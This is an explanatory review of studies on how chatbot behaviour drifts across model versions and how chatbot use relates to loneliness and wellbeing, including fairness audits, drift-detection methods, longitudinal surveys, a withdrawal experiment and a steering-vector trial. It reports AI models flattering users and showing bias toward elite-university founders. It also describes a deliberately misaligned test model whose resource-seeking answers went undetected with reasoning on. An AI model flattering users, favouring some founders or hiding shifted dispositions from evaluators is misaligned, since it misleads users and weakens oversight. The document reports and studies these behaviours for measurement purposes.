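A dated snapshot should be steadier than an alias. Facchini (2026) tested one twice, a year apart, in *Auditing a Moving Target*, a fairness audit in which language models acted as venture investors. The start-up's pitch stayed the same while the founder's name, gender and university varied. Each model received 5,400 requests, 25 for each of 216 combinations.

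Facchini audited four models on 14 September 2025. A year later, Google had shut one down, Mistral had retired another, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek's model from the service Facchini had used. Only gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under its old name. Facchini sent it exactly the same prompts on 14 September 2026 and again on 18 October.

The table shows how each characteristic affected the amount of money offered, in standard deviations. The baselines are White American names and universities in the United States. The last column is the change over the year divided by the change over the following five weeks.

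| Founder | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 10.2 |
| Woman | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 1.0 |
| French name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 4.1 |
| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 | 8.1 |
| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 1.8 |
| Latinx name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 | 1.1 |
| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 3.0 |
| University in China | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 | 2.2 |
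| University in Britain | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 6.1 |

Taken together, the nine effects changed over the year by more than chance would explain (*p* = 0.005), but it is less clear which individual effects changed. If every request counts as separate evidence, four changes were statistically significant, even after a correction for testing nine effects at once. The advantage of an elite university and the penalties for Chinese and British universities shrank, and the advantage of a French name disappeared. But the requests used only 36 names, and the model may react oddly to a particular name. When Facchini allowed for this, none of the nine changes was significant on its own.

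For women and for Kurdish and Latinx names, the change over a year was less than twice the change over five weeks, so it may be ordinary variation. The high ratios elsewhere are weaker evidence than they seem, because Facchini ran only one five-week repeat. The ratio of 10.2 for elite universities comes from dividing a one-year change of about 0.10 by a five-week change of about 0.01. Judging by the width of Facchini's confidence intervals, random variation alone would produce an average change of about 0.03, which would make the ratio between three and four.

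The audit has two other weaknesses. Facchini did not store the model name returned with each reply in 2025, and hypothesized drift only after collecting the data from both Septembers. The audit is therefore reasonable evidence of a modest shift in the overall pattern, but it does not show what caused the shift. Little time remains to check the result, because OpenAI plans to shut down the snapshot on 14 January 2027.

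### How a pinned model can change

One possible cause is a change in the infrastructure that runs the model. Facchini found a statement in OpenAI's documentation that the company makes such changes a few times a year and that they can alter the output of the same model. Anthropic promises that its pinned models will stay fixed, but the promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. In July 2026 Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) but a new safety filter.

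The amount of reasoning a model does could also explain why results differ between tests. Huang (2026) put twenty moral dilemmas to ten models in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, and treats four things as part of what was measured: the model version, the form of the request, the reasoning the model actually did, and the date. A model identifier fixes at most the version. When Huang requested a low level of reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 did none in 99.1 per cent of calls, and GPT-5.6 Luna did none in 60.5 per cent.

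Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often contradicted itself when Huang asked whether it approved of an action and then whether it opposed it. Reasoning removed most of that inconsistency. A provider can therefore change a model's answers, while the identifier and reasoning setting stay the same, by changing how long the model reasons at that setting. OpenAI did this by accident when it cut the reasoning time of GPT-5.2 Thinking. Huang's supplement also documents a case of changed behaviour under an unchanged identifier, and examines what command-line tools add to the requests they send.

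Even the model name returned with each reply may not reveal a change. In Facchini's audit, Claude Fable 5.1's preference for founders from elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, although the returned name stayed the same. Facchini repeated the audit only once, so could not say whether the rise was a lasting change or a fluctuation.

### Telling a change from noise

An unchanged model can give different answers to the same question because its output is partly random. Huang resent some prompts word for word days or weeks later. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5 per cent of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8 per cent of the time after two.

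GPT-5.6 Luna's answers matched its earlier ones only 85.6 per cent of the time. A silent update seems unlikely to be the cause, because agreement was no better after about three days (82.5 per cent, from a small sample) than after about two weeks (85.7 per cent). Luna's average position on the dilemmas also moved by only 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Kaplan (2026) bases a procedure on such repeats in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. The procedure starts with a null test, which puts the same questions to the same model twice. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Kaplan ran this test on 40 combinations of model and settings. On one set of questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval wrongly indicated a difference in two of the 40, the number expected by chance.

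The smallest change that the test would detect 80 per cent of the time is 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. With 30 questions in six wordings each, Kaplan could detect a change of about 3 percentage points in a model that answered consistently, but in less consistent models the change had to be 6.5 to 11 points. Halving the detectable change takes four times as many questions. If no change appears, Kaplan reports how large a change the test could have missed.

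Kirgis and colleagues did not report how small a change their audit could detect, as Kaplan points out, but their standard errors allow an estimate. If someone repeated the 14 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5 and the scores varied as much as before, the repeat would reliably detect a change in flattery only if it was larger than about 0.67. The original score was 0.78, so flattery would have to nearly disappear or nearly double. Comparing the two sets of conversations prompt by prompt might detect smaller changes, but a routine adjustment to ChatGPT's tone could easily go unnoticed.

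A test can also miss a change because of the settings used. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, then asked it about matters such as gaining more resources for itself. With reasoning on, it gave the desired answer 1.2 points less often than a model trained only on good advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning off, the gap was 30.4 points. Kaplan produced these changes deliberately in small open models, so it is unclear how often tests miss changes in commercial updates for this reason. Testing at the settings that participants use would still be sensible.

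Some monitoring methods are designed to detect any change in a model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this as a hypothesis test of whether the model's parameters have changed, using as few requests as possible. Such a test could alert a research team to an update within days, but the team would still have to find out whether the update affected warmth, flattery or anything else that matters to users.

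### The dispute over pooled studies of "GPT-4"

When a study reports only a model's name, uncertainty about which version was tested carries over into any review that includes the study. *JMIR AI* published an exchange about this problem on 15 October 2026. Leung and colleagues had reviewed studies of language models in mental health care, with a search running from November 2022 to March 2026. They combined four results under GPT-4 and four under GPT-3.5, and reported in their abstract that GPT-4 had the higher pooled sensitivity, meaning it caught a larger share of true cases.

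Zhang (2026) objected in a letter, *Same Name, Moving Target*, that "GPT-4" had referred to several snapshots during those years and that the pooled figure did not describe any system a clinician could use. Zhang wrote that the review had extracted only the model's name and type, and that most of the original studies gave no testing date. Zhang asked for the model version and testing date for each pooled study, a separate analysis of how much the studies without a version affected the result, and a note in the abstract that nobody had formally tested the difference between the models.

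Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026) answered in their *Authors' Reply* that they had extracted each study's model version and evaluation date and published both in an appendix. Where a study did not report them, they marked them as missing and did not guess. They agreed that the pooled figure was an average over several closely related models, and that the higher sensitivity was only descriptive and did not show that GPT-4 was better. They also pointed out that treatments in medical reviews are rarely identical across studies.

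The reply resolves the question of what the review extracted, and its comparison with other treatments is fair. An average over related models can be useful for someone who wants a rough idea of how such systems perform. But Johnson and colleagues did not say whether they would run the extra analysis or change the abstract. With four results per model, that analysis could hardly have separated the effect of the version from differences in patients, prompts and tasks. Johnson and colleagues say the same of their heterogeneity statistics.

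Zhang's main example was an old finding by Chen, Zaharia and Zou that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent between its March and June 2023 snapshots. The score on such a test depends on which numbers it includes. If all of them are prime, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100 per cent and one that always answers "not prime" scores zero, although neither can tell the difference. Both would score 50 per cent on an evenly mixed list. The fall may therefore reflect a change in which answer GPT-4 tended to give more than a loss of ability. Even so, two snapshots called GPT-4 behaved differently, and the snapshot's date would have been enough to tell them apart.

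### Whether versions are alike enough for the label not to matter

Successive versions of a chatbot behave alike in some respects. Facchini found that founders from elite universities had an advantage in all 16 runs of models from five companies over 13 months. When Facchini tested six models on six different pitches, the advantage held in 33 of the 36 combinations. A researcher who wanted to know only whether such models favour elite universities could have recorded just a name such as "ChatGPT", without the version.

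The size and form of the preference did vary. Among funded founders, DeepSeek's older model offered those from elite universities €30,435 more on average. Its successor offered them only €9,403 more, but the gap in funding rates in favour of elite-university founders rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have thought that the bias had shrunk. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites similar findings on updates in general, in which a new version scored better on average but worse on particular tasks.

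In the ChatGPT audit, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often when tested in the ChatGPT interface. That average hides a difference in timing that may matter to a distressed user. GPT-4o suggested help most often at the fourth turn and less often as the conversation went on, while GPT-5 did so increasingly often towards the end, when the simulated user was deeper into the delusion.

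In ChatGPT, GPT-4o scored about twice as high as GPT-5 for flattery. If flattery makes people more dependent over several months, a study that grouped users of both models under one label would average two quite different doses of flattery and might miss the effect. GPT-4o also varied between versions, which included a flattering update in April 2025.

### What the audits leave unknown about wellbeing

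No human user took part in any of these audits. In one of the ChatGPT conversations, the simulated user accepted repeated suggestions to get help, reported calling a crisis line, and kept chatting from an imaginary ambulance. A real person might have ignored the suggestions or closed the app. The fall in negative behaviour from 7.40 to 2.26 is good news about GPT-5, but nobody can tell from it how many delusions were prevented or whether users became less lonely.

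The conversations also had only 20 turns and used ChatGPT's temporary mode, so Kirgis and colleagues could not test how ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats affects a user over months. Some effects on people may not match the audit's scores. GPT-5 scored better than GPT-4o, but many users were upset when it replaced GPT-4o.

Repeated audits can show what users were exposed to in a given month. To link that to a questionnaire answered six months later, researchers also need each participant's exposure history. *Silent Updates* (2026) describes a similar gap in regulation, where the model named in compliance documents may differ from the one served to users.

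### What to log for each conversation

Johnson and colleagues want future studies to report the exact model and version, the date of testing, the access route, the prompts and the settings. Under TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting guideline for medical studies of language models, researchers should report the model's name, version and snapshot date. Both recommendations suit studies in which researchers send the prompts themselves. In a long wellbeing study, participants decide when and how to use the product, and its model may change from one day to the next, so the researchers need a record of every conversation.

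| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Model selected, and any model name or fingerprint returned with the reply | a router, fallback or redirect may have supplied another model |
| Date and time of every message | an alias or an update can change the model behind a name |
| Product, plan and route (app, website or API) | GPT-4o behaved differently in ChatGPT and through the API |
| Reasoning setting, personality, custom instructions and memory | these can change the replies of the same model |
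| Number of messages and minutes of use | the exposure history includes the amount of use |
| Full text, with the participant's consent | researchers can measure the behaviour directly |

Participants can't supply everything, because ChatGPT's users do not see its system prompt or safety filters. A study that can collect only two of these items should collect the time and full text of every message. Researchers can later match the times with a developer's release notes, and they can score the text for flattery or warmth even if they never learn which version produced it.

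## Year-long surveys and a two-week withdrawal experiment

Most wellbeing studies will never get a dated record of every conversation. Researchers don't need one if they study how using AI affects people, whichever versions those people use. Three studies published in 2026 take this approach. Two followed chatbot users for about a year, and one paid ChatGPT users to give up AI for two weeks.

### Four surveys in twelve months

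Lonely people may turn to chatbots, and using chatbots may also make people lonelier. A single survey can't separate these possibilities, because lonely people would report more chatbot use in either case. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tried to separate them by surveying the same people repeatedly over 12 months.

Hedrih reported in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026) that 2,149 adults completed at least one of the four surveys, which were about four months apart. Half lived in the United Kingdom, 28 per cent in the United States and the rest in Canada and Australia. Fewer than half (979) completed all four.

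Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes over the previous four months, such as getting advice on a life decision or having regular conversations. In each survey, between 26 and 30 per cent had done so. Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt and with a broader measure of social connection.

People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to report more social use of chatbots in the next, and people who increased their social use tended to feel more isolated four months later. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and about the same size. On the broader measure, Folk and Dunn found that people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but found no significant effect in the other direction.

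Dunn explained the difference in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. She argued that feelings of isolation come and go, while a sense of connection is closer to a stable self-image, which chatbot use would change only slightly. That is plausible, but the broader measure of connection can change within four months, because it fell after a breakup. If chatbots do reduce connection, the effect is probably much smaller than that of a breakup.

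The result for isolation may also be partly an artefact of asking only one question. Someone might use chatbots a lot because they are isolated, but understate their isolation in their first answer. Their chatbot use would then seem to predict a later rise in isolation, even though they were isolated from the start. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and caution against strong conclusions. Folk also warned against calling the pattern a "spiral", because other changes in people's lives could be increasing their chatbot use.

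The surveys provide little information about how quickly any effect appears. Each answer about chatbot use covers four months, and the answer about isolation in the next survey covers the following four. The observed pattern could result from an effect that takes anywhere from a day to most of eight months to appear.

Hedrih gives the intervals between surveys but no calendar dates, so the surveys can't be matched to particular model releases, and participants used whichever chatbots they liked. Even so, the models must have changed several times during the year. ChatGPT received major updates about every ten weeks while GPT-4o was its default model. If the whole year fell in that period, a regular ChatGPT user would have gone through about five updates, with one or two between consecutive surveys.

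### A year on Character.AI

Character.AI is a platform where people talk to characters, such as fictional heroes, romantic partners, therapists or the user's own inventions. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users in the United States, and 439 of them again after an average of 362.5 days. It measured how intensively people used the platform (including how long they spent on it and how much it was part of their routine), whether they used it for companionship, and how willing they were to tell it personal things. The wellbeing score was the average of six answers about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support.

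Intensive users tended to remain so and were more likely than others to still be on the platform a year later. By then, they used it more for company and confided in it more than their earlier answers about both would predict. Such lasting habits are one way effects can carry over from one model version to the next.

The link with wellbeing was weak. People whose use at follow-up was one standard deviation more intensive had wellbeing 0.08 standard deviations lower, after adjustment for their wellbeing and use a year earlier. Earlier wellbeing was a much stronger predictor (0.75). Intensity of use at the start had no clear direct link with wellbeing a year later (−0.03, *p* = 0.51). Zhang and colleagues infer that early use affects wellbeing by leading to later use. They estimate this indirect effect at −0.03 by multiplying the persistence of intensive use over the year (0.42) by −0.08.

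The year between the surveys gives this inference only limited support. The figure of −0.08 links two answers from the same follow-up questionnaire, so it can't show whether chatbot use or low wellbeing came first. Someone who was having a bad month may have spent more time on Character.AI because of it. To check whether timing mattered, Zhang and colleagues simulated each person's use between the surveys as a weighted mix of their first and last answers. The association with wellbeing stayed negative, but it weakened as they gave more weight to the first answer. This could happen if use lowers wellbeing and the effect soon fades, but also if low wellbeing leads people to use chatbots more.

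Zhang and colleagues propose that chatbots reduce wellbeing by taking time away from other people. Participants who used Character.AI more intensively at follow-up spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing (0.14). The product of these figures accounts for about −0.02 of the association between use and wellbeing, and −0.06 remains after adjustment for time with others. By these estimates, in-person contact explains less than a third of the association, although the abstract says it is the main explanation. The remaining −0.06 is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07), but that doesn't show it is zero. The first survey also didn't ask about time in person, so the study can't show whether it had fallen.

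The results may also understate what happens to the most intensive users, because they were less likely to return for the second survey. The analysis includes a correction for this dropout, but it can't fully make up for the missing answers.

Zhang and colleagues had no access to Character.AI's records of model updates, moderation policies or design changes, so they could not determine what had changed on the platform during the study. The first surveys ran from September 2024 to September 2025 and the follow-ups from August 2025 to May 2026, so two participants might have been in the study during entirely different months.

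Dated transcripts from the start and end of the year could have filled part of this gap. In an earlier survey by members of the same team, 244 of 1,131 Character.AI users donated complete transcripts, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

### Two weeks without AI

Neither survey could rule out that something else in people's lives affected both their chatbot use and their wellbeing. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by randomly choosing who would give up AI.

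The researchers recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They asked 306 to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to stop for one day. Asking the comparison group to stop briefly made it less likely that people would answer as they thought the researchers wanted, or that one group would drop out much more than the other. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages from any device. People who went the full two weeks without AI earned an $80 bonus. Among those who answered the final survey, 81 per cent of the 14-day group and 92 per cent of the one-day group had complied.

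Few participants used ChatGPT mainly for company. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84 per cent of them, and only about 3 per cent of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection.

The table shows how the 14-day group differed from the one-day group, in standard deviations, after allowing for their answers before the experiment.

| Outcome | During the two weeks | Two weeks afterwards |
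|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| Emotional state | no significant difference | 0.08 (not significant) |
| General wellbeing | no significant difference | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Feeling competent | no significant difference | 0.18 |
| Feeling autonomous | no significant difference | 0.18 |

The effect on loneliness was small and not very certain. Zhao and colleagues had planned their sample to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, three times the effect they found during the two weeks. When a true effect is much smaller than a study can reliably detect, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too large. The *p*-values for loneliness (0.03 during the two weeks and 0.02 afterwards) are also above the threshold of 0.005 that the guidelines for AI trials recommend.

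The two figures for loneliness don't show that the effect grew. The −0.10 is an average across several surveys over the two weeks and includes all 625 people, while the −0.16 comes from a different statistical model and includes only the 442 people who answered the follow-up. Judging by the *p*-values, the standard errors are about 0.045 and 0.07, so the 0.06 gap could easily be chance.

People who gave up AI reported more social support and more frequent in-person contact. They also had more social interactions each day than the comparison group, and the difference grew over the two weeks. Their working hours didn't change significantly. In written answers at the end, 42 per cent described better social interactions and about as many noticed little or no change. Only 8 per cent mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as by asking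 a relative for a recipe. Another 9 per cent credited having more free time or fewer distractions. Some of the benefit may therefore come from spending less time on a device, and giving up another app might have the same effect.

The average emotional state of the 14-day group did not change significantly. By contrast, some #keep4o protesters described losing GPT-4o as losing a friend. But the people in the experiment had volunteered to stop using their assistants, were paid for it, and knew they would get them back.

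Two weeks later, the 14-day group reported less loneliness, but they also reported using AI for less time than the comparison group (−0.43). Their loneliness may have stayed lower because they had not fully gone back to their old habits, rather than because the effect of the period without AI carried over. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in messages, sessions or minutes. The 14-day group may have cut down on other assistants, or they may have exaggerated how much they had cut down. If they exaggerated, they may also have slightly understated their loneliness.

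Zhao and colleagues suggest that some effects need more than two weeks to appear, which might explain the differences in competence and autonomy at follow-up. A more ordinary explanation is that people lost a useful tool and some of their freedom to choose while the extension blocked AI in their browser. Two weeks later they had both back and knew they had managed without AI. A longer experiment that blocked AI throughout could help decide between these explanations.

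ChatGPT's default model hardly changed during the experiment, at least for participants on the free plan. GPT-5.5 Instant became the default on 5 May 2026, the day before the first 105 people began. OpenAI updated it on 28 May, when that group should already have finished their two weeks without AI. The other 520 took part between 2 June and 7 July, when OpenAI logged no changes for free users. Most free users therefore returned to the same version they had given up, although their habits had often formed with much older models.

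### Whether account age measures exposure

Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the effect on loneliness depended on how people had used ChatGPT before. Daily minutes of use made no difference (0.002, *p* = 0.97), but giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people with older accounts (−0.11, *p* = 0.02). If this figure is per standard deviation of account age, as is usual in such models, people whose accounts were one standard deviation older than average saw about twice the average effect, and people whose accounts were one standard deviation younger saw almost no effect.

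Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes a bigger part of people's routines the longer they use it. If so, account age would roughly measure accumulated exposure, and the effects would build up over months or years.

The random assignment can't establish this. Among people with accounts of a similar age, those who gave up AI for two weeks were randomly assigned to do so, so the effect for each account age is a fair estimate. But the year people opened their accounts, such as 2023 or 2026, wasn't randomly assigned. Early users may be keener on technology, do more of their work at a computer or have fewer people to ask, and any of these could change how a break from AI affects them. People with old accounts are also those who found ChatGPT useful enough to keep using it daily, while many others who joined at the same time may have stopped.

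The result for daily minutes is some evidence against the idea that effects build up with total use. If they did, an hour a day for a year should have more effect than 15 minutes a day. But people estimated their own minutes, and their current use may be a poor guide to their use over several years. Being in the habit of using a chatbot could also matter more than the time spent on it, since someone who no longer asks colleagues for help may miss the same conversations whether they send ChatGPT five or fifty messages a day.

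The larger effect among older accounts could come from longer use, from the kind of people who joined early or from models that only they had used. Zhao and colleagues surveyed everyone within about two months, so the age of an account also indicates when its owner joined and which models they could have used. Someone who joined in June 2025 would have started with GPT-4o as the default, unlike someone who joined in January 2026.

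Repeating the experiment with the same people would help distinguish these explanations. If longer use increases the effect, people who joined in early 2026 should show a larger effect in 2028 than in 2026. If early users are simply different, the effect among the 2026 joiners should stay small. Because the models will have changed by 2028, any increase among these newer users would need to be compared with the change among people who joined earlier.

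### How soon effects appear

None of the three studies found an effect on loneliness that was absent after a few weeks but present after several months. The withdrawal experiment found an effect on loneliness within two weeks. But the harm, if there is any, may build up more slowly, because someone might take a year to get into the habit of asking ChatGPT instead of a friend and only a day to start asking the friend again.

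Experiments that give people a chatbot for a few weeks have so far found little effect on loneliness. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial, with Dunn as senior author, of 296 students in their first semester at university. Texting every day with another new student reduced loneliness, but chatting with a supportive chatbot reduced it no more than writing a sentence a day in a journal. The chatbot did improve mood compared with the journal, so a developer who measured only mood might have expected it to reduce loneliness too. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found no significant effect on people's social health and relationships over 21 days. These results could mean either that harm takes longer than three weeks to appear or that there was little harm.

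Longer use doesn't always go with more loneliness. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study of severely lonely students in China in which using Replika, a companion chatbot, reduced loneliness after one, three and five months. These students were much lonelier than typical chatbot users, and Replika is a different kind of product from ChatGPT, so the results may not contradict the withdrawal experiment.

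In the Character.AI study, recent use had a stronger link with wellbeing than use a year earlier. If the link is causal, this suggests that effects fade unless people keep using the chatbot. That would make effects easier to attribute to a particular version, because an effect that appears and fades within a few weeks could fall within the life of a single version, while one that depends on years of habit would involve many. A study could distinguish the two by surveying new users weekly for the first two months and monthly for the rest of the year, provided it also had a comparison group without the chatbot. Surveys four or twelve months apart are too infrequent for this.

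### What people could decide with these results

The withdrawal experiment is the most useful study for someone, such as an employer, deciding whether to give people access to AI. It randomly assigned people to keep or lose their AI assistants, so the absence of AI probably caused the difference in loneliness. The result applies to adults who used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks and would give it up for $40 a week. A school would need a separate study of children. Working hours stayed about the same, but people may have got less done in those hours. Zhao and colleagues don't recommend giving up AI altogether because they think its benefits are too great.

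The experiment offers little support for a daily time limit. It compared ordinary use with no use and did not test cutting down, for example from an hour to half an hour. Heavier daily users also gained no more from stopping than lighter users did. The two year-long surveys compared different amounts of use, but people chose how much to use the chatbots, so the comparisons don't show that a limit would make anyone less lonely.

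The evidence is good enough for modest advice to individual users. A two-week break takes little effort to try and may make a regular user slightly less lonely, especially if they spend some of the time with other people. Someone who wants company would probably do better to text a fellow student than a chatbot, though the University of British Columbia trial tested this only among new students, who have plenty of people around them. Dunn thinks turning to a chatbot is reasonable for people who have nobody else.

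A developer could learn very little from the experiment about which version to change, because the extension blocked 36 services at once and nobody swapped one version for another. The 0.10 reduction in loneliness could have come from losing something specific to GPT-5.5 Instant, such as its conversational tone, or something that any capable assistant provides. If people are lonelier because ChatGPT answers questions they used to ask a colleague, making it less flattering won't help, and making it more useful could make them lonelier. Zhao and colleagues propose that assistants should actively support contact between people, but they did not test such an assistant.

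A developer could repeat the withdrawal experiment after each major release and compare the results, but this would reliably detect only large changes in the effect. With 625 people each time, the standard error for loneliness would be about 0.045 in each experiment and 0.064 for the difference between them. The effect would therefore have to change by about 0.18 (2.8 standard errors), for example from 0.10 to 0.28, to be reliably detectable. Detecting even a doubling from 0.10 to 0.20 would take about 2,000 people in each experiment. The difference might still come from the time of year, or from changes in who was using ChatGPT.

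## A four-week trial of one behaviour on a fixed model

A developer deciding which behaviour to change needs an experiment that varies that behaviour and keeps the rest of the model the same. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment, run mainly by researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They used one model throughout, Llama-3.1-70B, whose weights anyone can download, and varied only how "relationship-seeking" it was.

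A relationship-seeking model presents itself as a person by joking, showing emotion or claiming personal experiences. It also builds the relationship, for example by telling the user more about itself over time. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 other models on the same behaviour, so researchers can use the results to make predictions about models that no participant used.

### How a steering vector works

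A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents every word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers called activations. Later layers compute the reply from these activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer while the model runs, without changing the model's weights.

Kirk and colleagues trained their vector on 15,896 examples. Each contained two replies to the same message, one relationship-seeking and one distant. Call the vector *v*, and let *d* be +1 when the researchers add it and −1 when they subtract it. Let *T* be the resulting change in the log-probability of the relationship-seeking reply, and *O* the change for the distant reply. Training searches for the *v* that makes this quantity as large as possible on average:

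log σ(*d* × β × (*T* − *O*))

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that controls how far the model can move from its original behaviour. The quantity grows if adding the vector favours the relationship-seeking reply when *d* is +1, or if subtracting it favours the distant reply when *d* is −1. The same vector can therefore make the model friendlier when added and colder when subtracted.

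A multiplier, λ, sets how much of the vector *v* is added. If the activations at the chosen layer are *a*, the steered model uses *a* + λ*v* instead. A negative λ subtracts the vector, and at 0 the model is ordinary Llama. The trial used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

A system prompt would have been a simpler way to change the model's manner, but participants can override those instructions through conversation. In simulated conversations, a request to be less friendly lowered the scores of prompted models by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a 10-point scale, while the steered Llama's score changed by less than 0.25 points. However, that test used steering multipliers of 1.5 and −1.5, which are stronger than any in the trial, and unsteered Llama's behaviour was about as easy to change as that of the prompted models. The weaker steering in the trial may therefore have been less resistant to such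 requests than the test suggests.

Steering doesn't always work evenly. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) tested 40 datasets and found several in which steering pushed almost half the inputs in the opposite direction. Kirk and colleagues tested their vector with 297 people. Ratings of how relationship-seeking the model was rose linearly with the multiplier, and its replies stayed coherent. This shows that the dose was even on average, which matters more over a month of conversations than whether every reply was friendlier.

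### Who took part and what they did

The main trial began with 2,028 adults, chosen to match the UK census on age, gender and ethnicity. They talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, up to 20 sessions. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five strengths, to either emotional and personal topics or debates about UK policy, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. This made 20 groups of about 100 people. Each person's assigned strength stayed the same for all four weeks.

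Participants rated the model after every conversation, answered questions about attachment every Friday, and completed wellbeing questionnaires before and after the month. About 90 per cent finished the trial, compared with 39 per cent of the people enrolled in the MIT and OpenAI trial.

In a comparison study, 1,506 other people had a single session with the model, and 1,303 of them answered questions again about a month later. Kirk and colleagues recruited both samples from the same pool but did not randomly assign people between the two studies. Differences between one session and a month of sessions are therefore weaker evidence than differences between strengths.

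The fieldwork ran from 1 April to 25 June 2025, so some participants may have used the flattering version of GPT-4o outside the study that April. Random assignment should have spread those people evenly across the five strengths.

### What happened over the month

The table compares the two friendlier strengths (0.5 and 1) with the two more distant ones (−0.5 and −1) and leaves out ordinary Llama. All differences are in points on a 0-to-100 scale.

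| Outcome | Friendlier minus more distant | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 7.4 | gap fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (not significant) | gap stayed about the same |
| Sadness when the conversations ended | 6.0 | rose in all groups, faster with friendlier models |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 | fell in all groups, faster with friendlier models |
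| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 | no clear change after the first week |
| Likelihood of seeking AI company in future | 5.8 | asked only before and after |

In the first conversation, people found the friendlier models 11 points more engaging. By the twentieth, that advantage had shrunk by 62 per cent, because people tired of the friendlier models and warmed to the distant ones at about the same rate. A developer who tested both kinds for a day would have chosen the friendlier one because of an advantage that mostly disappeared within a month. OpenAI relied on early reactions of this kind when it released the flattering update to GPT-4o.

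Attachment followed a different course. Kirk and colleagues measured "separation distress" by asking participants each Friday whether they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all groups. But most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access altogether, which in effect changed the question. The increase therefore doesn't show that people became more attached every week, though the 6-point gap between friendlier and more distant models is still a fair comparison.

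Kirk and colleagues interpret these results as "wanting" separating from "liking", as research on addiction has also found. They classify 23.4 per cent of participants as liking the model less over time while becoming sadder to stop using it. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 20 given a friendlier model instead of a more distant one. The comparison between groups is more informative than the 23.4 per cent, because the end of the study could have caused some of the sadness in every group.

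To measure behaviour as well as self-reports, the trial ended by letting participants either leave at once or stay to say goodbye to the chatbot, for the same pay. About 44 per cent stayed, compared with 28 per cent after a single session. The rate was highest for moderately friendly models, but many people also said goodbye to the coldest one, so friendlier and more distant models did not differ significantly overall.

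The friendlier models lifted people's mood slightly more after each conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month, and friendliness had no detectable effect on psychosocial health by the end. Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. The difference between friendlier and more distant models was −0.02 standard deviations for emotional health (95 per cent confidence interval −0.10 to 0.06) and 0.05 for social health (−0.04 to 0.13). These intervals make a large effect unlikely, but a small one could easily have gone undetected. Giving up every AI assistant for two weeks reduced loneliness by only 0.10 standard deviations, and changing one chatbot's manner might well have a smaller effect.

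People who discussed their emotions every day ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy (−0.09). Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had not. Kirk and colleagues therefore think discussing emotions more likely failed to help than caused direct harm, though this depends on comparing the two studies. Memory of earlier conversations had little effect on most outcomes.

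Appeal and attachment were highest at a multiplier of 0.5 and lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people recoil from a machine that claims too much emotion or experience. This rise and fall is important for predictions about other models.

### From the trial to a new release

Kirk and colleagues collected replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, using the same 100 prompts for each. GPT-4.1 then scored every reply from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. It also scored replies from Llama at the five steering multipliers used in the trial, so that other models' scores could be matched to a multiplier. The median model released in 2025 was equivalent to Llama at a multiplier of 0.28 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.39). Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year.

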